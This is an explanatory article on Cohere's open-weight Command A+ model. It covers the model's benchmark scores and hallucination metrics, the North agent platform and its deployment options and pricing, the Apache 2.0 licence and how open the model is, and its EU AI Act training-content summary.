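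Those two models are far too large for the hardware Cohere had in mind, so a fairer comparison is with models that a customer could run on one or two GPUs. Command A+ had no clear lead over those either. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored about the same with a seventh of the parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B has an eighth of the parameters, and five weeks before Cohere's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported that it scored 37 points with reasoning off and 42 with reasoning on.

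### Few answers, few false ones

Of all the models Artificial Analysis had tested by May, Command A+ was the least likely to give a false answer when it lacked the right one.

The test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct, and 28.0 as incorrect. The model has no documents or tools and is told to answer only if it is confident.

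Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unanswered questions. The net score and the hallucination rate are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. Command A+ answered 9 percent correctly. On the other 91 percent, it gave a false answer 14 percent of the time and avoided one 86 percent of the time. Its net score is therefore

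$$9 - 0.14 \times 91 = 9 - 12.7 \approx -4$$

It is easy to misread the 86 percent as the share of the model's answers that are true. Out of 100 questions, the model got 9 right and about 13 wrong, and it gave a partial answer or none to the other 78. More than half of its definite answers were false. The same calculation for three models from the 2025 paper puts this in context:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Share of definite answers that were right |
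|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 9 | 13 | 78 | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 54% |

When Command A+ answered a question, it was about as reliable as Claude 4.5 Haiku. Its hallucination rate was lower because it answered far less often.

A low rate is also hard to interpret without the model's other scores. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, in an August ranking by Artificial Analysis. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the net score, since a model that never answered would get 0. That is better than Command A+'s −4, though −4 was still a respectable result for an open-weight model in spring 2026. Artificial Analysis scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at −10, MiMo-V2.5-Pro at +4 and Kimi K2.6 at +6.

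This profile makes Command A+ a poor source of facts when it works without documents. If a lawyer asks it about case law, it will mostly answer that it does not know. The low accuracy matters less when it works with retrieved documents, because they supply the facts. Its caution may also help, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can call a search tool instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models of this type may suit such work, but they also point out that searching takes knowledge. A model that does not recognise an acronym in the question may search for the wrong thing.

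The test cannot show whether Command A+ keeps to a document it is given. A cautious model might fill fewer gaps from memory, and so attach fewer citations to remembered claims, but it might also decline to answer when the document contains the answer. A customer can test for both by asking some questions that the documents answer and some that they do not. It would make sense to include the instruction to answer only when confident, since the 86 percent was measured with it.

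By late autumn, two of Google's models had lower hallucination rates than Command A+, according to Artificial Analysis. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rate of 11 percent and a net score of 54, which means it got nearly 60 percent of the questions right. A model can therefore be both cautious and broadly knowledgeable, but no model that fits on two H100s is both yet.

### From 37 points to 6

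In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Command A+ at 6 points and placed it among the least intelligent open-weight models of its size. The median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters was 23.

The model had not become worse. Its weights were the same as in May, so the whole drop from 37 to 6 comes from changes to the index, which Artificial Analysis revised several times to keep up with better models. Two other models show what the revisions did to scores:

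| Version of the index | Main changes | Command A+ | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January to June | – | 37 | 54 | – |
| 4.1, June to August | Harder terminal and customer service tests; IFBench removed | – | 42 | 52 |
| 4.2 and 4.3, September | Long office projects, professional PDFs and business workflows added; GPQA Diamond removed | about 13 | 26 | – |
| 5.0, from October | Harder coding and science tests added; SciCode and the long-context test removed | 6 | – | 20 |

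The score of 13 for Command A+ is an estimate, made by applying the weights of version 4.3 to the model's scores on the individual tests. MiMo's scores for June and September come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its announcement of version 4.3. Qwen's score of 52 comes from *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026). By the time Willison wrote, Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved to version 4.1.1, a minor update that changed most scores by less than a point.

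MiMo lost about half of its score between May and September, and Qwen lost more than 60 percent between August and November, so a large drop was normal. Command A+ lost more, 84 percent, because the revisions removed the tests on which it did best. By October, the index no longer included any of the five tests in Cohere's comparison.

The weights in version 5.0.1 show where the remaining 6 points come from:

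| Test | What it asks | Weight | Command A+ | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long office projects with thousands of files | 15% | Below the scale | 0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes good enough for a real project to accept | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work in a terminal | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Harder terminal tasks | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
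| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 3% | 0.3 |
| HLE-Diamond | A revised Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Expert facts | 10% | about 10% | 1.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, false answers avoided | Caution when unsure | 5% | 86% | 4.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 2% | 0.1 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |

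The points add up to a little over 6, and about two thirds of them come from avoiding false answers. A program that declined every question and failed every task would score 5, the maximum for that component. Command A+ scores barely higher, so the index, which now suits much stronger models, is no longer very useful for measuring what the model can do.

The AutomationBench-AA result is the most relevant of the new results for Cohere's customers. The benchmark's 657 tasks come from finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, and use simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The agent must find out for itself which functions each program offers. It gets credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on a task if it breaks something it should have left alone. Command A+ scored 2 percent. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 62.2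 percent in September, close to the leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 68.5 percent, according to Artificial Analysis.

Command A+'s 2 percent on AutomationBench is hard to reconcile with its 81 percent on τ²-Bench Telecom, since both test office agents that use tools. The telecom test covers one kind of business and a narrow range of faults, whereas AutomationBench spans many programs. The telecom tasks are also public, while Artificial Analysis uses a private set of AutomationBench tasks. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not, but there is no direct evidence that Cohere did. It is also unclear from the overall AutomationBench score whether Command A+ failed to complete the objectives or lost its credit by breaking something.

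### How fast rivals improved

Comparing scores within a single version of the index shows rivals' progress without the effect of harder tests. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on version 4.1 and was one of the two best open-weight models. An updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53 in August on almost the same scale. On version 4.3 in September, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which had been among the leaders in spring, scored 26. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 42 and was only the third strongest open-weight model.

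Small models improved just as quickly. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* noted that the previous version, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 38 on the same index. Willison called the new model "truly astonishing" because it scored within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.8 27B take up 54 gigabytes and fit on a single H100. Cohere's argument that Command A+ was unusually capable for its hardware was doubtful in May, and by August it no longer held for the kinds of work in this index.

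Vals AI, another benchmarking company, also ranks Command A+ low. The model scored 24.6 percent on the company's composite benchmark, the Vals Index, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, and appears to rank last of 18. On Vals AI's other tests, it places between 44th of 111 and last of 58.

### The case for efficiency

Qwen3.8 27B gets its higher score by reasoning at great length, while Command A+ writes little and finishes quickly, as the figures from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* and its late-November listing of Cohere's models show:

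| Model and setting | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, most reasoning | 20 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 10 | 13.3 |
| Command A+ | 6 | 2.9 |
| North Mini Code | 3 | 2.0 |

At its highest reasoning setting, Qwen took about ten times as long per task as Command A+. It generated 128 million tokens across all the tests, more than twice as many as Command A+. Even without reasoning, Qwen took more than four times as long, though it also scored higher.

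These times depend partly on the servers. Artificial Analysis measured Qwen at 64 tokens per second on the APIs of Alibaba and others, well under half the speed of Command A+ on Cohere's own API, so the gap could be quite different on a customer's own GPUs. Artificial Analysis also lists a cost of $3.53 per task for Qwen and $0 for Command A+, but this isn't a useful comparison because Cohere's API is free up to its rate limit.

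A short time per task also means less when the model fails nearly all the tasks. Some of these tests allow an agent 500 turns or more, and a model that stops after a few will look efficient. The speed of Command A+ is an advantage on work it can do reliably, such as looking up a clause in a contract or drafting a routine reply. The current index leaves out such tasks because they are too easy. A company choosing between the two models could run a few hundred of its own requests through both and compare how long each takes per correct answer.

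## North, the workplace platform the model was built for

Employees use North to ask questions about their company's information, draft documents and hand routine tasks to agents. Cohere developed Command A+ from its experience running North with customers for a year. In North, the model does the reading, reasoning and writing, while the platform connects it to the company's data and controls what each person and agent may do.

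### How the parts fit together

Connectors link North to the programs where a company keeps its information. Cohere's *Introducing North* (2025) lists Gmail, Outlook, Slack, Salesforce, SharePoint and shared network drives. Developers can connect in-house programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving language models access to tools and data. North also offers outside data, such as the more than five million company profiles advertised in Cohere's *Crunchbase in North*.

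North searches all this with Compass, Cohere's search system, according to McKay's *Cohere Launches North, a Secure AI Workspace for Enterprise Productivity*. Compass combines the Embed and Rerank models with a document parser called Parse.

An employee can create an agent by describing the job in ordinary words. *Cohere opens up its North AI agent builder to businesses* (Hemmadi, 2025) gives the example of an investment analyst whose agent gathers financial data and summarises the earnings of the companies the analyst follows. An automation then repeats the job every quarter.

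North's memory carries information from one session to the next. The model's weights don't change as people use it, so North has to store this information separately and add it to the model's input when needed.

Administrators decide who may use each agent, tool and data source, and North checks these permissions against the company's existing login system. Autonomy policies determine which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval.

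Customers can choose where all of this runs:

| Setup | Where Command A+ runs | Who operates the GPUs | What leaves the customer's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the customer's premises | The customer's servers | Customer | Only what connectors send to outside services |
| Private cloud | A closed-off part of a cloud provider's data centre | Customer, on rented machines | Only what connectors send to outside services |
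| Air-gapped | Servers with no outside connection | Customer | Nothing |
| North with Model Vault | Dedicated machines that Cohere manages | Cohere | Everything in the model's input, plus what connectors send |

An air-gapped installation of North cannot reach Gmail, Crunchbase or the web, so it can only use files and programs inside the network. Cohere said in 2025 that North needed as few as two GPUs. Command A+ alone nearly fills the memory of two H100s, so a customer that also runs the search models will probably need more than two GPUs.

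### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a purchasing manager asks North whether a supplier owes a penalty for late deliveries, and then wants to send the supplier a claim. Cohere's descriptions of the individual parts suggest roughly this sequence, although the details may differ:

| Step | What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check which sources and tools the manager may use | North |
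| 2 | Scan the question for personal data and hostile instructions | North |
| 3 | Add tool descriptions and relevant memories to the question | North |
| 4 | Decide what to look up and write a search query | **Command A+** |
| 5 | Find the penalty clause in the contract | Compass |
| 6 | Read the clause and write a query for the delivery database | **Command A+** |
| 7 | Run the query and return the delivery dates | North |
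| 8 | Work out the penalty and write an answer with citations | **Command A+** |
| 9 | Draft an email to the supplier when the manager asks for one | **Command A+** |
| 10 | Show the draft to the manager and send it after approval | North |

Command A+ runs four times, and each time its input contains the conversation so far. According to Cohere's *Model Vault with North*, only those four steps run on Cohere's machines when a company uses Model Vault. But by step 8, the input includes the penalty clause and the delivery dates, so a company whose rules forbid contract text from leaving its own network would have to run the model itself.

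### From North to North 2

Cohere first offered North to selected clients in January 2025, according to BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North*. It made the platform generally available on 6 August. Co-founder Nick Frosst said large companies could by then set it up in weeks instead of months.

North 2 came out on 5 October 2026. Its main technical change is a new harness, the software that runs the cycle of model calls and tool calls. According to *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* (Riley, 2026), the harness works through multi-step tasks and brings in a person where a step needs approval. Employees can share agents across the company, so other teams don't have to rebuild them. They can also package a procedure as a "skill" that many agents can use, and put common documents in shared libraries. North 2 can create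 slide decks, dashboards and small apps from a written request.

The other big change is that administrators can see how many tokens each user and agent consumes, set limits for individuals or groups, and cap usage for the whole company. An agent stuck in a long loop can run up a large bill if the customer pays for its model by the token. It would slow everyone else down if the model runs on the customer's own GPUs. Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic offer spending limits too, but theirs cover only usage on their own platforms.

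Cohere also presented memory as a strength of North 2, but the platform already had a memory system in May, when Cohere tested Command A+ on it. Paul Teyssier, a Cohere vice president, told Kerner that context now lasts longer across sessions and agents, but he did not say how much longer. Cohere published no benchmarks for North 2. Teyssier said applications are harder to benchmark than models and that Cohere was working on data it could share.

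### Which models North 2 runs

At its general release in 2025, North ran on Cohere's own language and search models. Cohere's announcement, *North 2*, describes the new version as "model agnostic", so customers can use Cohere's models or bring others. Administrators choose which models each team gets.

Customers who don't want to host another company's model can get one through Model Vault, which can serve as the source of models for North. Cohere's *Supported Models* lists these outside families:

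- from China, DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM, Xiaomi's MiMo and Alibaba's Qwen
- from the United States, Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Microsoft's Phi
- from France, Mistral's Ministral, Devstral and Leanstral

The list names only model families, so a customer has to check the catalogue for a particular version. The choice of model could matter a great deal for agents, since GLM-5.3 far outscored Command A+ on AutomationBench.

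Cohere may also have built another model for the platform. Its August 2026 price list, *Standard Vault Pricing*, includes a "North Large" at the same hourly rate as Command A+. Cohere's release notes up to late November announce no model by that name, so it could be a version of Command A+ adapted for North or a different model.

### Cohere's three tests inside North

At the launch of Command A+, Cohere reported how the model performed in North on three internal tests:

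| Test | Task | Command A+ compared with Command A Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Question Answering | Answer company questions using cloud files connected through MCP | 20% better |
| Data Analysis | Carry out data science tasks on uploaded spreadsheets | 32% better |
| Memory Usage Quality | Answer questions using information from an earlier session | 54%, up from 39% |

The text of the launch post does not specify whether the first two gains are relative or in percentage points. If Command A Reasoning had scored 50 percent, a relative gain of 20 percent would raise the score to 60 percent, while a gain of 20 points would raise it to 70. "Improved by 20%" normally means a relative gain. If it does here, the memory result is the largest of the three gains, since a rise from 39 to 54 is 15 points, or 38 percent.

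Other language models graded the answers in all three tests. This is common for open-ended work, where many different answers can be acceptable, but grading models make mistakes and may score a longer or more confident answer above a better one. Companies usually check them against human graders, but Cohere reported no such check in its post and did not name the models. The questions are not public either, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

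These results are still more relevant to North's customers than mathematics competition scores, because the model had to work with the platform's files and memory. They are good evidence that customers who used Command A Reasoning in North should upgrade. They are less useful for choosing a model for North 2, because Cohere compared Command A+ only with its older model, and on the old harness. A score of 54 percent suggests that the model often failed to make good use of what North had stored.

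### What customers report

The most detailed case is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI. Cohere (2026) describes how CoreWeave rebuilt its customer support with North in 90 days. CoreWeave runs North in its own data centres, and its support engineers use it from Slack.

When a CoreWeave customer reports a problem, an engineer starts a North agent that collects details such as the customer's region and computing cluster. The engineer checks and confirms the ticket. Other software then opens a channel for the problem and brings in the engineering teams that North recommends. A second North agent searches CoreWeave's documentation and its reviews of past tickets, then suggests a solution.

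The average time to solve a problem fell from 4–8 days to 2–5 days, or from 6 days to 3.5 using the middle of each range. Cohere attributes the improvement to both North and better internal procedures, but doesn't separate their effects. CoreWeave had also reduced the number of tools its engineers used, which might have saved time without any AI. Routing became more accurate, but Cohere gives no figure. Customer satisfaction stayed between 4.9 and 5.0 for most tickets.

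All these figures come from Cohere's marketing, and CoreWeave is also a supplier to Cohere. CoreWeave's *Cohere Accelerates Training of North, Agentic AI for Enterprise* describes the Nvidia cluster it provided for Cohere's training runs. Both companies therefore had a reason to present the project as a success. The project also predates Command A+, so its results don't show how well this model performs in customer support.

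Other customers have given opinions but no measurements. Foteini Agrafioti, data and AI chief at the Canadian bank RBC, told Hemmadi that the bank tested technology from several developers before it bought North as its main generative AI system. It chose Cohere because the company focuses on businesses and its tools can run on the bank's own hardware. In Cohere's August 2025 announcement, she said RBC was "pleased with our results to date". The Korean company LG CNS uses North internally and for its clients, and Cohere says the two companies won a contract with South Korea's foreign ministry.

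For North 2, Cohere supplied a statement from Jacob Rideout, technology chief of the security company HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer's agents handle untrusted data from several departments, and Rideout said the company turned them on only "once we could see and control what the agents were doing".

### What customers pay for when the model is free

A company can download Command A+ and run it on its own GPUs without paying Cohere. It would then have to build or buy the connectors, permission checks, memory and usage controls that North provides, and keep them working as its other software changes. North customers pay Cohere to do this work and to provide support and any customisation.

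Cohere does not publish North's prices. In 2025, it charged a per-user fee that varied with the features the customer wanted, not with usage. Frosst told Hemmadi that paying by the token had made some workers avoid agents for fear of running up their company's bill. By October 2026, according to Kerner, the price depended on the scale and complexity of the deployment, including usage patterns, so heavy use can affect the price again, at least when Cohere and a customer negotiate a contract. Sacra's *North Private Deployment for Regulated Enterprises* points out that private deployment lets Cohere sell multiyear software contracts, which bring in steadier income than API calls.

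Model Vault is for customers who want a model to themselves but don't want to operate GPUs. Cohere installs and updates the model, adds capacity when demand rises, and guarantees at least 99.9 percent availability, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. Unlike the free API, Model Vault has no rate limits. When the model runs there, the rest of North can run on servers without GPUs, according to Cohere's *Introducing Model Vault* (2026).

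In August 2026, Cohere listed Command A+ at $57.50 per hour for each instance, or running copy. At that rate, one instance running all year would cost about $504,000. Customers could pause an instance when they didn't need it, or negotiate a lower price for a longer commitment. For the search models, the published annual prices were 26 to 29 percent lower than paying by the hour for a full year. A similar discount would bring Command A+ down to about $360,000–375,000 a year.

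Cohere has since switched to charging by the hour for each GPU. The cost depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs each copy of the model needs, and how many copies are running. A customer with few users may therefore save money by choosing a smaller model.

Vaults are either standard or encrypted. By default, Cohere keeps no prompts or responses from either type. Encrypted vaults also protect data while the GPU is processing it, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read it. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks cryptographic evidence that the vault is running in this protected mode. Cohere's *Model Vault Overview* lists standard vaults in the United States, the EU and Canada, but encrypted ones only in the United States, with the other two regions "coming soon". For now, a European public body that needs both this protection and processing within the EU has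 to host the model itself.

Letting customers choose outside models also makes Cohere's income less dependent on its own models. If a customer replaces Command A+ with DeepSeek in a vault, Cohere still collects the GPU fees and the payment for North. A weak benchmark result for Command A+ therefore reduces Cohere's income less than it would for a company that sells only access to its own models.

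But North faces strong competitors. In a July 2026 survey reported by Kerner, 61 respondents clearly named their main platform for running agents. Microsoft led with 41 percent, followed by Anthropic with 28, the LangChain tools with 10 and OpenAI with 7. That leaves 14 percent, or about nine respondents, for Cohere and everyone else. The sample was small and self-selected, so the exact shares are unreliable.

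Cohere argues that North 2 reduces the risk of being tied to one supplier, because customers can replace its model, harness, search and embedding components. Leaving North altogether would probably be harder, because although a customer could keep using the Command A+ weights, it would have to rebuild its agents, automations and permission rules on another platform.

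## What the Apache 2.0 licence permits and what Cohere disclosed

Cohere released the earlier Command models under CC-BY-NC 4.0, which ruled out commercial use without a separate agreement. Command A+ uses Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. The licence does not require Cohere to explain how it made the model, and Cohere has published far more about running Command A+ than about training it.

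### The two licences compared

CC-BY-NC 4.0 comes from Creative Commons, which writes standard licences mainly for creative works such as texts and pictures. Apache 2.0 comes from the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software projects.

| Subject | CC-BY-NC 4.0 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Changing the model | For non-commercial purposes | For any purpose |
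| Passing on copies | For non-commercial purposes | For any purpose, including sale |
| Patents | No rights | A licence to the contributors' patents that the model necessarily uses |
| Trademarks | No rights | No rights, except to describe where the model came from |
| Duties when passing on copies | Credit the creator, link to the licence, mark changes | Include the licence, mark changed files, keep existing notices |
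| Effect of a breach | The licence ends, but revives if the user fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it | No general termination clause, though the permission covers only use within the terms |
| Warranty | None | None |

"Non-commercial" in the first licence means not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment, so the purpose of the use matters, whoever the user is. A bank's researchers could probably have published a study of Command A's mistakes, but the bank could not have used the model on its help desk without an agreement.

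Cohere also required people who downloaded its earlier models to agree to an acceptable use policy, according to the European Open Source AI Index (2025), a project that rates how open AI models are. For Command A+, Cohere applies its Usage Policy to deployments under its commercial contracts. The downloadable version is licensed under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses.

The patent clause matters because permission to copy a model does not include permission to use the patented methods in it. If Cohere held a patent on part of the model's design, the old licence would have let researchers copy the weights but left Cohere free to sue them for running the model. Apache 2.0 prevents such a suit, but it cannot cover patents held by anyone else, such as a chipmaker or a rival laboratory. A user who sues someone claiming that the model infringes a patent loses the patent licence but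 keeps the permission to copy.

Both licences are irrevocable for users who follow the terms. Cohere could publish its next model under stricter conditions, but it cannot withdraw the rights it has granted for Command A+.

Whether copyright protects model weights is still largely unsettled, because they are calculated by a computer rather than written by a person. If it doesn't, users may not need a copyright licence, but a company's lawyers will usually prefer explicit permission to relying on that argument.

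### A bank that fine-tunes the model and sells a service

Suppose a bank trains Command A+ further on its old loan files to summarise new loan applications better. Apache 2.0 lets the bank use the result without paying Cohere a fee or reporting what it has done. The earlier licence would probably have required an agreement even for in-house use.

The bank then starts selling the service to smaller lenders, which send loan applications to its servers and receive summaries. Apache's notice duties apply only when someone distributes copies of the model, and the bank distributes none. It can therefore keep the new weights secret and need not mention Cohere.

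One lender wants its own copy because it is not allowed to send customer data to another bank. If the bank supplies one, it must include the licence text, mark the files it changed and keep Cohere's notices. It can charge for the copy and set its own terms for its changes. It can advertise the product as built on Command A+, but it cannot sell it under Cohere's name. The bank should also check whether the weights might reveal details of past borrowers, because a fine-tuned model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

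If a summary then omits a large debt and the lender loses money, Cohere has accepted no liability. Apache 2.0 also excludes any warranty that the model doesn't infringe other people's rights, so it offers the bank no protection if a publisher sues over the weights. The bank may promise its customers that protection, but only at its own expense. A company that wants Cohere to share these risks has to negotiate a commercial contract.

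### Was it Cohere's first Apache release?

Cohere had released models under Apache 2.0 before Command A+. Its research arm used the licence in February 2024 for Aya 101, a text model that covered 101 languages. On 26 March, eight weeks before Command A+, Cohere (2026) released Transcribe, a speech recognition model with 2 billion parameters, under the same licence. VentureBeat, citing a post by Gomez, reported that the Apache licence was a first for the company, but this is true only of a narrower group of models, such as the Command family.

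A catalogue of models for Dell hardware lists Cohere's Transcribe as "gated", meaning users must request access before downloading it. Anyone who has a copy may still pass it on under Apache 2.0.

Gomez credited Frosst with championing the licence decision. In the press release, Frosst argued that when a few big companies control AI, people can do little to shape how their systems work or develop. Cohere also has a commercial reason for the decision, because it can charge for North and for hosting even though the weights are free.

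Cohere has since used Apache 2.0 for some models but not others. The licence covers Transcribe Arabic, released in July (Cohere, 2026), and Transcribe 2 and its smaller Nano version, announced on 7 December. The weights of North Small Translate are for non-commercial use only. A business can therefore translate its contracts with Command A+ without paying Cohere a licence fee, but it needs an agreement to use North Small Translate, the cheaper specialist model.

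### Is it open source?

In its press release, Cohere called Command A+ both "open-source" and "fully open-weight". Artificial Analysis called it an open weights model. VentureBeat stressed that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had approved the licence, which is true, but the OSI approved Apache 2.0 as a software licence and did not assess this model. In October 2024 it published a separate definition of open-source AI, which covers the training as well:

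| Part | What the OSI definition requires | What Cohere published |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters, under open terms | All the weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| Code | The complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it | Code for running it |
| Data information | Enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | A general description that names one dataset |

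Command A+ meets the first requirement of the OSI's definition but falls well short of the other two. The definition does not require developers to release the data itself, since privacy or copyright law may prevent that. Some free-software advocates criticised the OSI for this concession.

Apache 2.0 defines the source form of a work as "the preferred form for making modifications", and much of the disagreement is about what that means for a language model. For conventional software, it means the code that programmers write, because the finished program is hard to change. On one view, a language model is different because anyone who has the weights has what they need to modify it. The bank in the example started from the weights and added its own files, so it had no use for Cohere's training data. Repeating the original training would have cost far more and gained it nothing.

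That works for adding skills, but less well for finding out why the model behaves as it does. Nobody outside Cohere can check whether the AIME questions were in the training data, or remove one unreliable source and train again. Users of open-source software can routinely do similar things, such as tracing a fault to a line of code. "Open-weight" is therefore the more accurate name, and using it doesn't change the rights the licence grants. The European Open Source AI Index also prefers "open weights" and reports that it got companies such as Mistral to stop using "open source" for models of this kind.

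A graded scale avoids the argument over the word. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives up to 18 points and converts the total to a score out of 100. The leaders score 89. They include Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The last column below is an estimate, made by applying the published criteria to Cohere's disclosures:

| Component | Maximum | Olmo 3 | Command A+ (estimate) |
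|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Licence for weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access to training data | 3 | 3 | 0–1 |
| Licence for training data | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Description of the method | 3 | 3 | 1–2 |
| Training code and its licence | 3 | 3 | 0–1 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 7–10 |
| Score out of 100 | 100 | 89 | 39–56 |

The ranges reflect judgement calls. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* gives one point for "partial data source detail", and Cohere's short description may or may not qualify. Even the upper estimate is far below the 83 points of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so a commercial company can disclose much more than Cohere did. But Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it gives up less of its business by explaining how to train a model. When it announced the index, Artificial Analysis (2025) acknowledged that competition and safety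 can both be reasons to withhold information.

### What Cohere says about the training

The documentation describes two main phases of training. In pre-training, the model learned from a large collection of unlabelled material by self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the material itself, so nobody has to label it. If a sentence in the collection reads "The invoice is due on Friday", the training software can show the model the first five words and check its prediction against the sixth.

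Cohere then post-trained the model on labelled data, using supervised fine-tuning on example requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning. In its training privacy notice, Cohere (2026) lists tool use, coding, safety, mathematics and languages as the focus of post-training for its models in general.

The training data came from public sources, specialised data vendors and Cohere itself. Cohere's own data includes work by human annotators and synthetic data, which is generated by software. Pre-training uses more public web content, while post-training relies more on data from vendors and Cohere. Cohere removes duplicates and filters out toxic or low-quality content. It also filters out websites such as social networks to reduce personal information. If customers permit it, Cohere may train on what they type into its hosted models, after removing identifying details. It receives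 no training data from customers who run the model themselves.

The notice also claims that Cohere's models "do not memorize or store training data". That is too strong for language models in general, which can reproduce parts of some training documents even though they do not keep them as files. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from OpenAI's GPT-2, including people's names and contact details.

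In its descriptions of the model, Cohere does not give the exact number of training tokens, the share from each source, the computing power used, or how it rewarded answers during reinforcement learning. Without these details, another laboratory could copy the model's design but not its training.

### The summary that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Developers must use an official template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

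The EU began enforcing this duty on 2 August 2026. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) is dated two days earlier:

| What the template asks for | Cohere's answer |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
| Private datasets from third parties | No names, only fields such as education, government and science |
| Most relevant domain names crawled | Types of content, without any domain names |
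| Crawlers | A link to a web page, and a statement that Cohere stopped using its own crawler before August 2025 |
| AI models used to make synthetic data | Command A and other internal models, and possibly others |
| Latest date of data collection | Up to April 2026 |

The last answer and the knowledge cutoff of 1 April 2025 can both be right, because Cohere could have collected older documents in 2026 or commissioned new examples of office work that contain no news.

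A newspaper could not tell from this summary whether Cohere had used its articles. Common Crawl regularly publishes new versions of its archive, each with different pages, and anyone who knew which versions Cohere used could search them for the newspaper's website. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) points out that most developers leave the version out. None of the developers the lab had assessed by August named the websites they crawled.

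The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries from A+ to F. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Command A+ a C for transparency and a C for usefulness. Several models compare with it as follows:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
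| Command A+ | C | C |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek V4 | D+ | D+ |

Cohere's summary is about as informative as those of the large American AI companies, and a little more useful by the lab's measure. Cohere's partner Aleph Alpha got the top grade for transparency. The lab could not find summaries for three other Cohere models that it believes need one: North Mini Code, North Micro Vision Instruct and Tiny Aya Base. It calls that assessment preliminary.

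### How the AI Act treats open models

The Act normally requires developers to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. It exempts some models from both requirements if the developer releases them under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use them. The exemption does not require developers to publish training data, so a model can qualify for it and still fail the OSI's definition of open source, as Command A+ appears to do.

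All open-model developers must still provide the training summary and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. The law firm Steptoe also lists the copyright policy among developers' obligations. Lawmakers kept both duties because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train them.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

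$$C \approx 6\,N D$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 consists of two operations per parameter to compute a prediction and about four to work out how to change the weights. With 25 billion active parameters, Command A+ would cross the line at about 67 trillion tokens. Training on 20 trillion would take $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data add to the total, and Cohere has not published its own figure, but the model is probably below the line.

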